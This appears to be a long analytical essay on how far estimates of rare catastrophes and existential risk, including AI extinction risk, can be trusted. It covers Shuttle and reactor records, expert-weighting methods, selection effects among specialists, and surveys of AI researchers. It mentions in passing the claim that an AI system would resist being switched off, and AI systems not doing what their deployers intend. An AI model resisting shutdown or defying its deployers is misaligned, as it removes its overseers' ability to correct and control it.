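Enough experience has eventually accumulated to check some estimates of rare disasters. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He found that people at NASA disagreed widely about the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the vehicle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

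The Shuttle's first 24 flights were all safe, and that record favoured the managers' risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight over an estimate of 1 in 100 by about 1.27 to 1. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, and Columbia was lost in 2003. The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights. The chance of exactly two losses in that many flights was 24% if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

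That comparison is biased towards the engineers, because Feynman collected their opinions after the first accident. It is fairer to count only the 110 flights that followed, one of which ended in disaster. The probability of exactly one disaster in 110 flights is 37% on the engineers' figure and 0.11% on the managers', so the evidence still favours the engineers' figure by more than 300 to 1. The engineers weren't exactly right either, since NASA later calculated that the risk was about 1 in 10 on the early flights and about 1 in 90 on the last ones.

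Both groups were specialists, so the case doesn't compare experts with laypeople, but the people closest to the hardware were far more accurate than those who had to defend the programme to Congress. An outsider could also have caught the managers' error before any Shuttle was lost. Feynman cites a safety officer who counted 121 failures in almost 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. He thought that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. There is no comparable record against which to check estimates of extinction risk.

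Estimates of nuclear reactor accidents took longer to test. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, commissioned by the US government, put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its engineers used fault trees, among other methods. To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with a failure, works backward through the combinations of faults that could cause it, gives each fault a probability, and adds or multiplies these to get the probability of the failure. A 1978 review concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and could not determine whether the estimate was too high or too low.

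In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then, American commercial reactors had run for roughly 450 reactor-years, so the study's figure implied about a 2% chance of a core melt by that date. A figure ten times higher would have implied about 20%. An observer in 1979 could reasonably have concluded that the study's estimate was much too low.

Since then American reactors have run for several thousand more reactor-years without another core melt. The probability of exactly one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years is 19% if the true rate is 1 in 20,000, and 21% if it is 1 in 2,000. So even after half a century, the American record alone can't distinguish the original estimate from one ten times higher. The worldwide record looks worse, with five melted cores in about 20,000 reactor-years. But the study analysed only two American designs, both very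 different from the Chernobyl reactor, and a single tsunami caused three of the five melts, at Fukushima. Operators everywhere also changed their practices after 1979, so the early and late years do not measure quite the same risk.

The study was more useful on how accidents would happen. It had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk, and at Three Mile Island coolant escaped through a stuck valve while the operators misread the situation. Specialists can evidently be right about how an accident would happen even when nobody can tell how accurate their estimate of its probability is.

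### Forecasts of nuclear attack

In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told an audience of scientists that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years. The political scientist Graham Allison wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the next decade was more likely than not. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 specialists in security and proliferation. On average, they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world at 16% within five years and 29% within ten.

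None of these attacks took place, but that is much stronger evidence against some of the forecasts than others. If "certainty" means 99%, the peaceful decade after 1960 was 99 times as likely under a forecast of 1% as under Snow's. The same ratio is about 2 for Allison's forecast and only 1.4 for that of Lugar's respondents. One non-event can refute a forecast of near certainty, but it is only weak evidence against a forecast of 29%, and it cannot show that 1% was right.

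A longer record is more informative about high rates. Lugar's respondents were in effect assuming a risk of about 3.4% a year. If that rate had held since Nagasaki, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear attack would have been about 6%, which is some reason to think the average risk has been lower. But 81 years without an attack are only 1.4 times as likely at a risk of 0.1% a year as at 0.5%, although the chance of an attack over the next century would be about 10% at the lower rate and 39% at the higher one.

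Warnings can also change the outcome. Lugar had co-sponsored the programme that paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union, and people who feared a stolen bomb worked to prevent one. We can't know what would have happened without their efforts, so the fact that the decade passed safely does not prove that they exaggerated the danger.

### Where published estimates come from

Few published estimates of existential risk rest on records as good as those for rockets and reactors. In the review by Beard and colleagues, 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Beard and colleagues accept expert opinion as a method, since other sciences use it successfully, but they rate individual judgements "very low" for the handling of uncertainty. Authors tend to give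 a precise number surrounded by vague language when they could have stated a range.

Other estimates extrapolate from smaller events. For attacks with biological weapons, researchers have assumed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. Eight billion deaths is eight such increases from 80. If each increase makes attacks three times rarer, an attack that kills eight billion is 6,561 times rarer than one that kills 80. If each makes them five times rarer, it is 390,625 times rarer. A modest disagreement about small attacks, of which there have been few, therefore becomes a sixtyfold disagreement about the largest. The method also assumes that the same pattern holds up to the largest attacks, which nobody can check.

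An author's wish to seem reasonable sometimes affects an estimate. Martin Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four steps leading from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. Beard and colleagues report that he openly selected his evidence to avoid appearing alarmist, which made his estimate less informative, though perhaps more persuasive.

Some arguments use almost no evidence about particular threats. The doomsday argument is that, if a person alive today is a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, humanity is unlikely to have most of its history ahead of it. Different versions have produced estimates ranging from a chance of extinction below 2.5% within 5,100 years to a 20% chance within a century. Beard and colleagues think such arguments may still help people choose a starting probability. In most sciences the starting probability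 hardly matters, because there is soon enough data to outweigh it. When data are this scarce, two careful people who start with very different probabilities will still disagree widely, and neither can use the record to show that the other is wrong.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to test experts before using their opinions. His "classical model" works as follows.

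1. The experts answer the questions of interest and also about ten "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.
2. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value.
3. The organisers score each expert's calibration on the seed questions, and how narrow the ranges are.
4. They multiply the two scores to obtain a weight, usually give no weight to experts whose calibration is very poor, and combine the answers to the real questions accordingly.

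Each expert's answers divide the possible values into four regions: below the range, from its bottom to the median, from the median to its top, and above it. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the true value falls in these regions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The organisers calculate 2*n* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *p* stands for these expected shares, *s* for the observed shares and *n* for the number of seed questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

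Two hypothetical experts each answer ten seed questions. For the first, the true values fall in the four regions 1, 4, 5 and 0 times, which gives a score of about 0.68. The second is overconfident, with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six of the ten true values fall outside this expert's ranges, when only one would be expected to, and the score is about 0.002. The first expert therefore gets more than 300 times as much weight as the second, before accounting for the width of their ranges. Fame and seniority don't affect the weights.

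Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. It beat a simple average of the experts in 32 of them, but this test was lenient because it used the same seed questions that had set the weights. When they calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions and judged the result on the rest, the weighted combination still won in 26 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. It won because its ranges were about twice as informative, although its calibration was somewhat worse than the simple average's. That may not be a good trade for existential risk, where overconfidence is the main worry.

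Beard and colleagues accept the method's track record but doubt that it suits existential risk, because no seed question can test how well someone predicts an unprecedented event. An organiser could use short-term AI milestones as seed questions, but nobody knows how skill at predicting those relates to skill at predicting long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that short-run accuracy in the XPT was almost unrelated to views on extinction, so weighting people by their scores would have barely changed the combined estimate. Seed questions also usually ask for quantities, and an expert can estimate those well without being able to tell a 1-in-100 danger from a 1-in-10,000 one.

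The available substitutes for seed questions are weaker. Experts can rate one another, but such ratings mostly measure reputation. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked experts on sea-level rise the same question two years apart, without letting them see their first answers, to find out whose judgements were stable. But an expert who gives the same number twice may have a settled understanding or may simply not have learned anything in between.

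Cooke's method looks more promising for individual steps in a chain of events. Organisers could test experts on how quickly past epidemics spread or how harvests responded to past volcanic eruptions, and then ask them about a worse epidemic or a greater loss of sunlight. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, also sees a limited role for experts' probabilities, treating them as an addition to other evidence and asking when it is sensible to collect them at all.

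### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-range questions, does not require the true answer. In the version Karger and colleagues describe, organisers choose forecasters with excellent records, divide them at random into teams, and pay each team for predicting the median of another team's forecasts. A team can find out within days how well it predicted another team's 25-year forecast of engineered pandemics.

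Paying teams to predict each other's answers is meant to reward honest study of the evidence. If one team is going to study the evidence and report its honest conclusion, the other can best predict that conclusion by studying the same evidence and reaching its own. Honest effort by both teams is then an equilibrium, meaning that each team's strategy is the best reply to the other's. But there are other equilibria. If everybody answered 50% to every question, everybody would predict perfectly without studying the evidence. The teams could also secretly agree on a number or copy a well-known one. Separating the teams and assigning people to them at random makes such arrangements harder, and Karger and colleagues argue formally that suitable rules leave honest effort as the only equilibrium.

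Even then, the method rewards forecasters for predicting what careful people are likely to conclude, and careful people may share a mistake. It also gives forecasters a reason to hold back unusual knowledge, which specialists are the most likely to have. Suppose a biologist has found a reason to put some risk at 10%, expects most forecasters to say 1%, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the other team will find the same reason and adopt her figure. If the penalty is the squared error, her best answer is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. She still believes the risk is 10%, but her answer reveals very little of what she knows.

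Karger and colleagues call the method a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it has been shown to reduce noise or bias or to help predict real outcomes. They report that scores for predicting other forecasters correlate highly with scores for predicting events, at least in the short run. To test this further, they recommend "shadowing", which means asking forecasters to predict both the event and the other team's answer. Organisers can score the prediction of the other team's answer immediately, then compare that score with the score for the event forecast once the outcome is known.

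The XPT participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk from AI and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, from every other source too. Participants who were strongly convinced of the danger from AI tended to overestimate others' long-range forecasts of it. Their own forecasts were especially extreme for the distant future but not for the next few years. We would expect this if people are less careful when they won't be embarrassed by the result, but also if these participants had a coherent theory in which the danger arrives late.

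That these participants misjudged their colleagues suggests they did not fully understand why others disagreed with them. It is weaker evidence that they were wrong about AI, since a person can be right about a danger and mistaken about how many others recognise it. The questions that resolve in 2030 will allow a better test. If the people who best predicted the other participants' views in 2022 also best predicted events over the following eight years, there will be more reason to believe their low estimates for 2100. It will still take judgement to decide how much accuracy over eight years tells us about accuracy over seventy-eight.

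## Whether the field selects people who already believe the risk is high

In a field with little feedback, people may largely keep the opinions they arrived with. People who think a danger is negligible rarely make a career of studying it, so most specialists probably took the danger seriously before they began. Their agreement may then reflect who joined the field more than what anyone found out. If so, the fourth premise of the argument for trusting careful thinkers is doubtful, because this selection may cancel the gain from study.

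Philosophers of religion are a useful comparison. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an essay on this problem, reports that 70% of them accept or lean towards theism, against 16% of all philosophers in the same survey. They know the arguments about God better than other philosophers do, but an atheist could reply that religious people are more likely to take up the subject. If selection were the only cause, theists would have to be about twelve times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in it. That isn't absurd, but the percentages don't rule out that some specialists became believers because the arguments are good.

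This selection can happen even if nobody is biased. The essay's example is a group of perfectly rational people who share the same values but happen to come across different evidence. Each enters the field where further research seems most worthwhile. Those who happen to see more alarming evidence will think the danger is more worth studying, so they will enter the field more often, and its average estimate will be too high. One reader objected that rational people who share what they know should end up agreeing. The author replied that they would have to share every belief with everyone faster than they formed new ones.

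### How strong a filter it takes

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 1%, and estimates from people who have not studied it scatter symmetrically around that figure on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. About two-thirds of these people would then give an answer between 0.1% and 10%.

In this model, selection raises the field's median estimate before any entrant has studied the risk. If only people whose estimate is above 1% enter, the median entrant is at the 75th percentile of the whole population. That is 0.67 standard deviations above the middle, and 10 to the power 0.67 is about 4.7, so the field's median is 4.7%. If only people above 10% enter, they come from the top 16% of the population, and their median is 1.41 standard deviations above the middle, or about 26%. The model gives roughly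 2% of people an estimate above 100%, but capping those at 100% doesn't change either median.

The filter can also be gradual. If each tenfold rise in a person's estimate only doubles their chance of entering the field, the field's median is still just under 5%. The assumed scatter is realistic too. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of AI researchers in which a quarter put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. On a logarithmic scale, a bell curve with those quartiles has a standard deviation of 1.04 powers of ten.

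The XPT's specialists gave an estimate of extinction risk six times as high as the superforecasters' estimate, so fairly mild selection for people who already believed the risk was high could account for most of the gap. Nobody has measured this selection, so we don't know whether it did, and an outsider can't correct for it by just dividing the specialists' estimates by five.

How evidence changes people's estimates after they enter the field matters as much as who enters. Suppose it moves each entrant's estimate part of the way towards the true value, again measured in powers of ten.

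| Part of the gap that evidence closes | Median if only people above 1% enter | Median if only people above 10% enter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 26% |
| Half | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| Nine-tenths | 1.2% | 1.4% |

When the evidence is good, it hardly matters why people joined the field. An astronomer may have started studying asteroids out of dread, but counts of the objects near the Earth will correct any exaggerated fear within a few years. Initial opinions are probably also closer together on such subjects, which weakens the filter. With a standard deviation of a factor of two instead of ten, the 1% cut-off would give a median of only 1.6%. By contrast, initial opinions about extinction from AI or an engineered pandemic differ enormously, and little that happens in a working lifetime can correct them.

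The evidence also has to come from outside the group. If entrants mostly read one another's papers, their estimates will converge around 4.7% or 26%, and outsiders will see a growing consensus that is no more accurate than before. People who learn that a risk is small may leave for other work, and the next survey of the field will then miss those whose views changed most in response to evidence.

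### AI researchers at large

Surveys about AI give some idea of how estimates vary with people's involvement in the subject. The broadest try to reach AI researchers in general. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that since 2023 the organisation has written to every author it can contact from six leading publication venues. In 2023 the median researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5%. The results of the December 2024 round came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the median as 10% and the mean as 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

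About 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited replied, compared with 15% in 2023. Some 760 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, which is less than 4% of those invited. How far the results apply to the researchers who did not reply depends on how closely they resemble those who did.

AI Impacts has a fairly good case that its 2023 survey did not mainly attract people with a strong interest in AI risk. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and respondents were paid, which gave people without strong views a reason to take part. Of those who answered any question, 95% finished the survey, so sceptics did not quit in large numbers when they reached the questions about extinction. The median risk estimate was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and they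 are unlikely to have taken part out of a strong interest in the subject. Some of the response bias may even have lowered the estimates, because researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied less often than others and gave higher estimates.

Even if the median estimate among researchers in general is sound, those who go on to specialise may still be disproportionately people who already believed the risk was high. In the same survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject were about twice as likely as those who had thought little about it to give an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance.

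Critics have also objected to the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. AI Impacts points out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. That answers the charge that the survey focused on extinction from the start, but respondents may still have given percentages without having a view, simply because they were asked for them.

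The rise from 5% to 10% has at least two possible explanations. There were fewer replies, so the mix of people answering may have changed. Researchers had also seen another year of AI progress, and Portfolio reports that they had moved their estimate of when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans from 2047 to 2042.

In the University College London survey, 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the survey, are openly critical of AI Impacts. They report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both figures can be right, because they include different groups of the people who responded to the team's 99,516 invitations. The higher figure includes all 7,595 who started the survey, and the lower one includes only the 4,260 whose answers the team analyzed.

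The two surveys' results differ less than their organisers' views, and neither result suggests that researchers are preoccupied with extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers worried most about malicious use, misuse and misinformation, while 4% named alignment and control. Portfolio reports that in the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

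### People who work on the risk

Estimates are much higher among people whose careers focus on the danger. The organisers of a 2026 summit on existential risk surveyed the leaders and researchers due to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with half the answers between 14% and 50%. A 2021 survey asked 44 people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%.

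In *existential risk from ai survey results*, a writer who had tried to predict the 2021 answers was surprised by how high they were, but had correctly guessed that staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long been pessimistic about AI, would give much higher estimates than everyone else. That difference could arise because organisations hire people who already agree with them, or because colleagues persuade one another.

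| Group | Year asked | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT's AI specialists | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Attendees of an existential risk summit | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| People working on long-term AI risk | 2021 | A drastically worse future because of AI | 30% |

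The rows describe different events, and the lower rows mostly describe broader ones. One summit respondent, for example, put extinction alone below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant further possibility. The XPT's specialists gave lower estimates than AI researchers in general, perhaps because their question covered only extinction and had a deadline. So the estimates do not rise steadily with involvement in the field. But people who work full-time on the risk give estimates several times as high as those of AI researchers in general, and differences in wording seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

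The AI Impacts answers allow a rough test of how much selection alone could raise a group's estimates. Of the researchers surveyed in December 2024, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, and about half of those put it at 25% or more. If existential risk organisations recruited at random from the researchers who said 10% or more, and the recruits learned nothing further, their median would be about 25%, the same as at the summit. The exact match is partly luck, because a different cut-off would give a different figure and summits also draw people who were never AI researchers. Still, selection alone could explain the summit figure, even if the attendees had discovered nothing about the risk.

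An audience at Harvard University gave even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event on AI risk, the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' 5%. The study attributes this partly to who chose to attend. However, although its question was adapted from the AI Impacts survey, it asked about "unimpeded" AI development, offered ranges instead of free answers, and was asked more than two years later. Most of the audience had presumably not spent years on the subject, so people who are merely interested in AI risk can evidently give high estimates too.

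Reporters also introduce selection when they choose which specialists to quote. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes twelve interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with current and former staff of the leading AI laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some insiders are very worried, but they give almost no indication of how many are.

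### A small community with few funders

Specialists on different threats may also have entered the field through the same community. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use resources for the greatest possible benefit, and many of its members regard existential risk as a priority. According to figures that a reader quoted from the XPT's full report, 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

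Those percentages don't show how much the movement affected the experts' median. If every expert who had been to a meetup gave an estimate above the median, then only about one in seven of the others did, and the median mostly reflects the movement's influence. If the two groups gave similar estimates, meetup attendance explains nothing. Comparing the groups' estimates would be more informative than counting their members. However, nuclear specialists and experts from other fields in the tournament gave the same 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe. Selection into a community worried about catastrophes could explain that agreement, while selection into nuclear studies can't.

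Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticised this community in *Democratising Risk* while they were researchers at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that study existential risk. They argue that its most influential approach rests on three uncommon commitments: that humanity should explore becoming something more than human, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the very distant future can matter more than effects on people alive now. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey favoured consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes the second commitment. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view may be correct, but they argue that relying on it alone is risky when the questions affect everyone.

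Few people pay for the research. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a funder founded by two billionaires, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of it on existential risk, and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Elon Musk gave the $10 million that started another institute. A researcher who concluded that AI posed no serious danger might struggle to find the next grant, which could filter people out of the field long after they entered it.

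However, selecting people for these unusual values weakens the selection for high risk estimates, because people with such values would join the field at a lower estimate. A person who thinks trillions of future lives are at stake has reason to work on a danger even at a probability of 0.1%. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may want a much higher probability before giving up another career. The same values can also raise estimates, because the definitions that Cremer and Kemp criticise count a permanent end to technological progress as an existential catastrophe.

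### The highest of several estimates

A related distortion would remain even if people entered the field at random. Suppose five threats each carry a true risk of 1%, and someone estimates each one independently, with errors as large as those in the model above. The highest of the five estimates will typically be about 13%. Someone who picks the option with the highest of several noisy estimates is picking it partly for its error, so that estimate is probably too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

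The curse affects a researcher who works on whichever threat looks worst, a donor who funds work on it and a journalist who looks for the most alarming number. The usual remedy is to move every estimate towards the average, and to move noisier estimates further. If the true risks vary about as much as the estimates err, the right adjustment is halfway to the average on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of 13% among threats that average 1% would then fall to a little under 4%.

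That is still the highest of the five if all the estimates are equally noisy. In practice, estimates for AI are far less certain than those for asteroids, so the AI estimates should come down further. AI could easily remain at the top after this correction, but a large raw estimate does not guarantee it.

### Sceptics and forecasters pass through filters too

People who dismiss a danger are self-selected too. In the model with the 1% cut-off, those who stay out of the field have a median estimate of 0.21%, which is too low by the same factor that the specialists' median is too high. With a 10% cut-off, those who stay out make up 84% of the population and their median of 0.63% is nearly right, while the specialists' is too high by a factor of 26. Since very few people work on existential risk, ordinary outsiders' estimates are probably less distorted by selection than specialists' are. This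 reasoning doesn't extend to public sceptics, many of whom write about the subject because they find the alarm foolish.

AI researchers as a whole are also a selected group, but they lean towards optimism. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of them thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a survey of the British public. Fewer than 1% said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. People who expect a technology to do harm seldom spend their careers building it. Researchers paid by the industry also have a financial reason to be optimistic. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of Palisade's interviewees, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her, SMARTmania reports. Because the profession selects for optimism, a selection effect is a less plausible explanation for its median estimate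 of 5% or 10% than for the summit's 25%.

Superforecasters earned their title on short-run questions, which tend to reward people who expect little change. That expectation is usually sound, but it can mislead forecasters about a technology that improves quickly, as it did on the XPT's AI benchmarks. Generalists who became convinced that AI might end humanity may also have left forecasting to work on the problem, which would remove the most worried people from the pool.

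Not all good forecasters give low figures. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, published much higher estimates of AI risk in September 2022, and Metaculus users were also more worried than the superforecasters. These groups may have attracted people already interested in AI, so their estimates don't show that the higher figures are right, but they make it hard to claim that forecasting skill leads to low ones.

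Specialists' beliefs may also follow from the evidence. If a risk is high and study reveals it, specialists will give higher estimates than outsiders, just as they would if the field attracted people who already believed the risk was high. Tetlock's proliferation experts showed that people who choose to study a threat don't necessarily exaggerate it, at least when there are weapons programmes to examine.

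Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Experts who were more familiar with safety concepts tended to be more concerned, which could mean that the arguments persuade those who learn them or that only worried people bother to learn them. But 78% of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although most knew little about some of AI safety's central ideas. For many of them, this mild concern, at least, cannot have come from long study of the safety literature.

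Superforecasters hardly changed their minds after months of exposure to the specialists' arguments. This is some evidence that study alone does not produce high estimates, though the superforecasters also began with their own outlook. A better test would record people's estimates before they enter the field and again several years later, and would track those who leave. If entrants who began sceptical became more worried, and those who began worried did not become less so, selection could not explain the change. Researchers would still have to find out whether evidence or colleagues had changed the sceptics' minds.

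## What to do when informed people disagree, and when to defer

An outsider usually has to choose between specialists and their critics without knowing whether the specialists became worried by studying the subject or were worried before they began. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) discusses how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert over another when the two contradict each other. The layperson can't decide by checking the answer, because someone able to do that would not need an expert.

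Goldman uses "expert" in two senses. In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a field's main questions and the skill to answer new ones. In the weak sense, an expert knows the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it, but may be wrong about the main questions. People who study existential risk are clearly experts in the weak sense. Outsiders want to know whether these researchers are also experts in the strong sense when estimating the chance of extinction.

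### Goldman's five signs

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might have: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each side, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Laypeople can seldom settle a disagreement between experts by judging the arguments directly, because they can't tell whether the technical premises are true. But they can learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts everything the other says and the other never replies, the first probably knows more. Goldman gives much less weight to quick and fluent answers, which coaching can also produce. In debates about existential risk, each side has replies to the other, and people who have argued about a danger for years will be fluent whether or not they are right. Plain language can also mislead. Most people understand the claim that an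 AI system would resist being switched off, but that doesn't mean they can assess it.

Goldman counts degrees and professional licences as third-party appraisals, because the institutions that grant them have judged that the holder knows the field's accepted methods and facts. A doctorate in virology is good evidence that someone knows virology. But no institution examines people on the probability of extinction. The closest qualification is perhaps the title of superforecaster, but superforecasters earned it on short-run questions.

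Experts' interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In the debate over existential risk, several groups have interests that could bias them. Many specialists depend on a few funders who think the danger is serious, while researchers at AI companies earn their living from the technology. Superforecasters have less money at stake in either answer. Goldman is more worried about biases that affect a whole field, because they also affect the colleagues whom a layperson might ask for a second opinion. For example, a research community may habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract funding, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

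Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Today only someone with special knowledge can say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. A layperson who sees someone repeatedly get such questions right can infer that the person knows something, without learning any astronomy. Proven experts can also vouch for the people they train, so checking a few records can justify trusting many people.

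Nobody has a proven record on extinction, so no one can start the chain. Short-run forecasts are the usual substitute, but Karger and colleagues warned before the XPT's results came out that these help only if the events forecast are real precursors of a catastrophe. Goldman's signs therefore help most with single steps in an argument and least with the final probability.

### When agreement is weak evidence

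The remaining sign is agreement, which is easy to count and easy to overrate. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule. Suppose an expert would believe some claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Learning that she believes it multiplies the odds in its favour by 80/20, or 4. A second expert's agreement multiplies them again, by

P(second believes it | first does, and it is true) ÷ P(second believes it | first does, and it is false).

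A guru's disciple believes whatever the guru believes, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. They also don't change if the second expert adopts the first one's view 40% of the time, whether or not it is true, because the ratio is still 1. The second expert's agreement raises the odds only if that expert would have been more likely to disagree had the first been wrong. If the two probabilities were 90% and 45%, the odds would double again, to 8.

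The second expert might meet this condition by using separate evidence or by looking for flaws in the first expert's reasons. Goldman accepts that laypeople can often presume some independence among scientists, who are supposed to criticise one another. But when opinion is divided, a small group of reliable and independent people can outweigh a larger one. He says he would not favour creationism over evolutionary theory even if creationist scientists were in the majority.

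Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but argues that opinions can sometimes add something even when they are not independent. He thinks Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement plainly helps in at least one kind of case, when the follower compared several teachers' past results before choosing one. That choice is evidence about the teacher, even if the follower has copied the teacher ever since. For example, a young researcher's agreement would add something if they joined the field after checking which forecasters had been right about AI, but not if they joined because their friends had.

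Existential risk specialists give numerical estimates, and for these there is a simple measure of how much a crowd is worth. Suppose *n* experts make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. If the variance of each error is σ², the variance of the error in their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent experts has an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

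*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 80 experts, about as many specialists as the XPT had, and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 80/24.7, or about 3.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts count as | 80 experts count as | 1,000 experts count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.2 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

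The effective number of independent experts never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, doubling the number of specialists from 80 to 160 raises the effective number by only about 0.05. Consulting ten people from another field would raise it by as much as 2.7, if their errors were unrelated to the specialists'. An outsider should therefore look for a different kind of expert before more of the same kind. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of extinction, since measuring errors requires knowing the answers, but it is unlikely to be low among specialists who read the same papers and attend the same meetings.

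A whole field's agreement can also be weak evidence, because people who doubt a danger may work on something else. Suppose there is a 95% chance that specialists would agree a danger is serious if it were, and an 80% chance that they would agree even if it weren't. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that the danger is serious by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Someone who began with 10% confidence should move to just under 12%. If the 80% figure were 20% instead, the same consensus would raise that person's confidence to about 35%.

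Disagreement would be more informative in such a field. Specialists would have a 5% chance of disagreeing if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not, so disagreement would cut the odds that the danger is real to a quarter of what they were, lowering 10% confidence to less than 3%. An outsider can apply this without knowing the exact percentages by asking what the specialists would be saying if the danger were imaginary. Asteroid specialists would be reporting that they had found no asteroids on dangerous orbits, but it is much harder to say what specialists in AI risk would be reporting.

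### Whether an expert's view should replace one's own reasons

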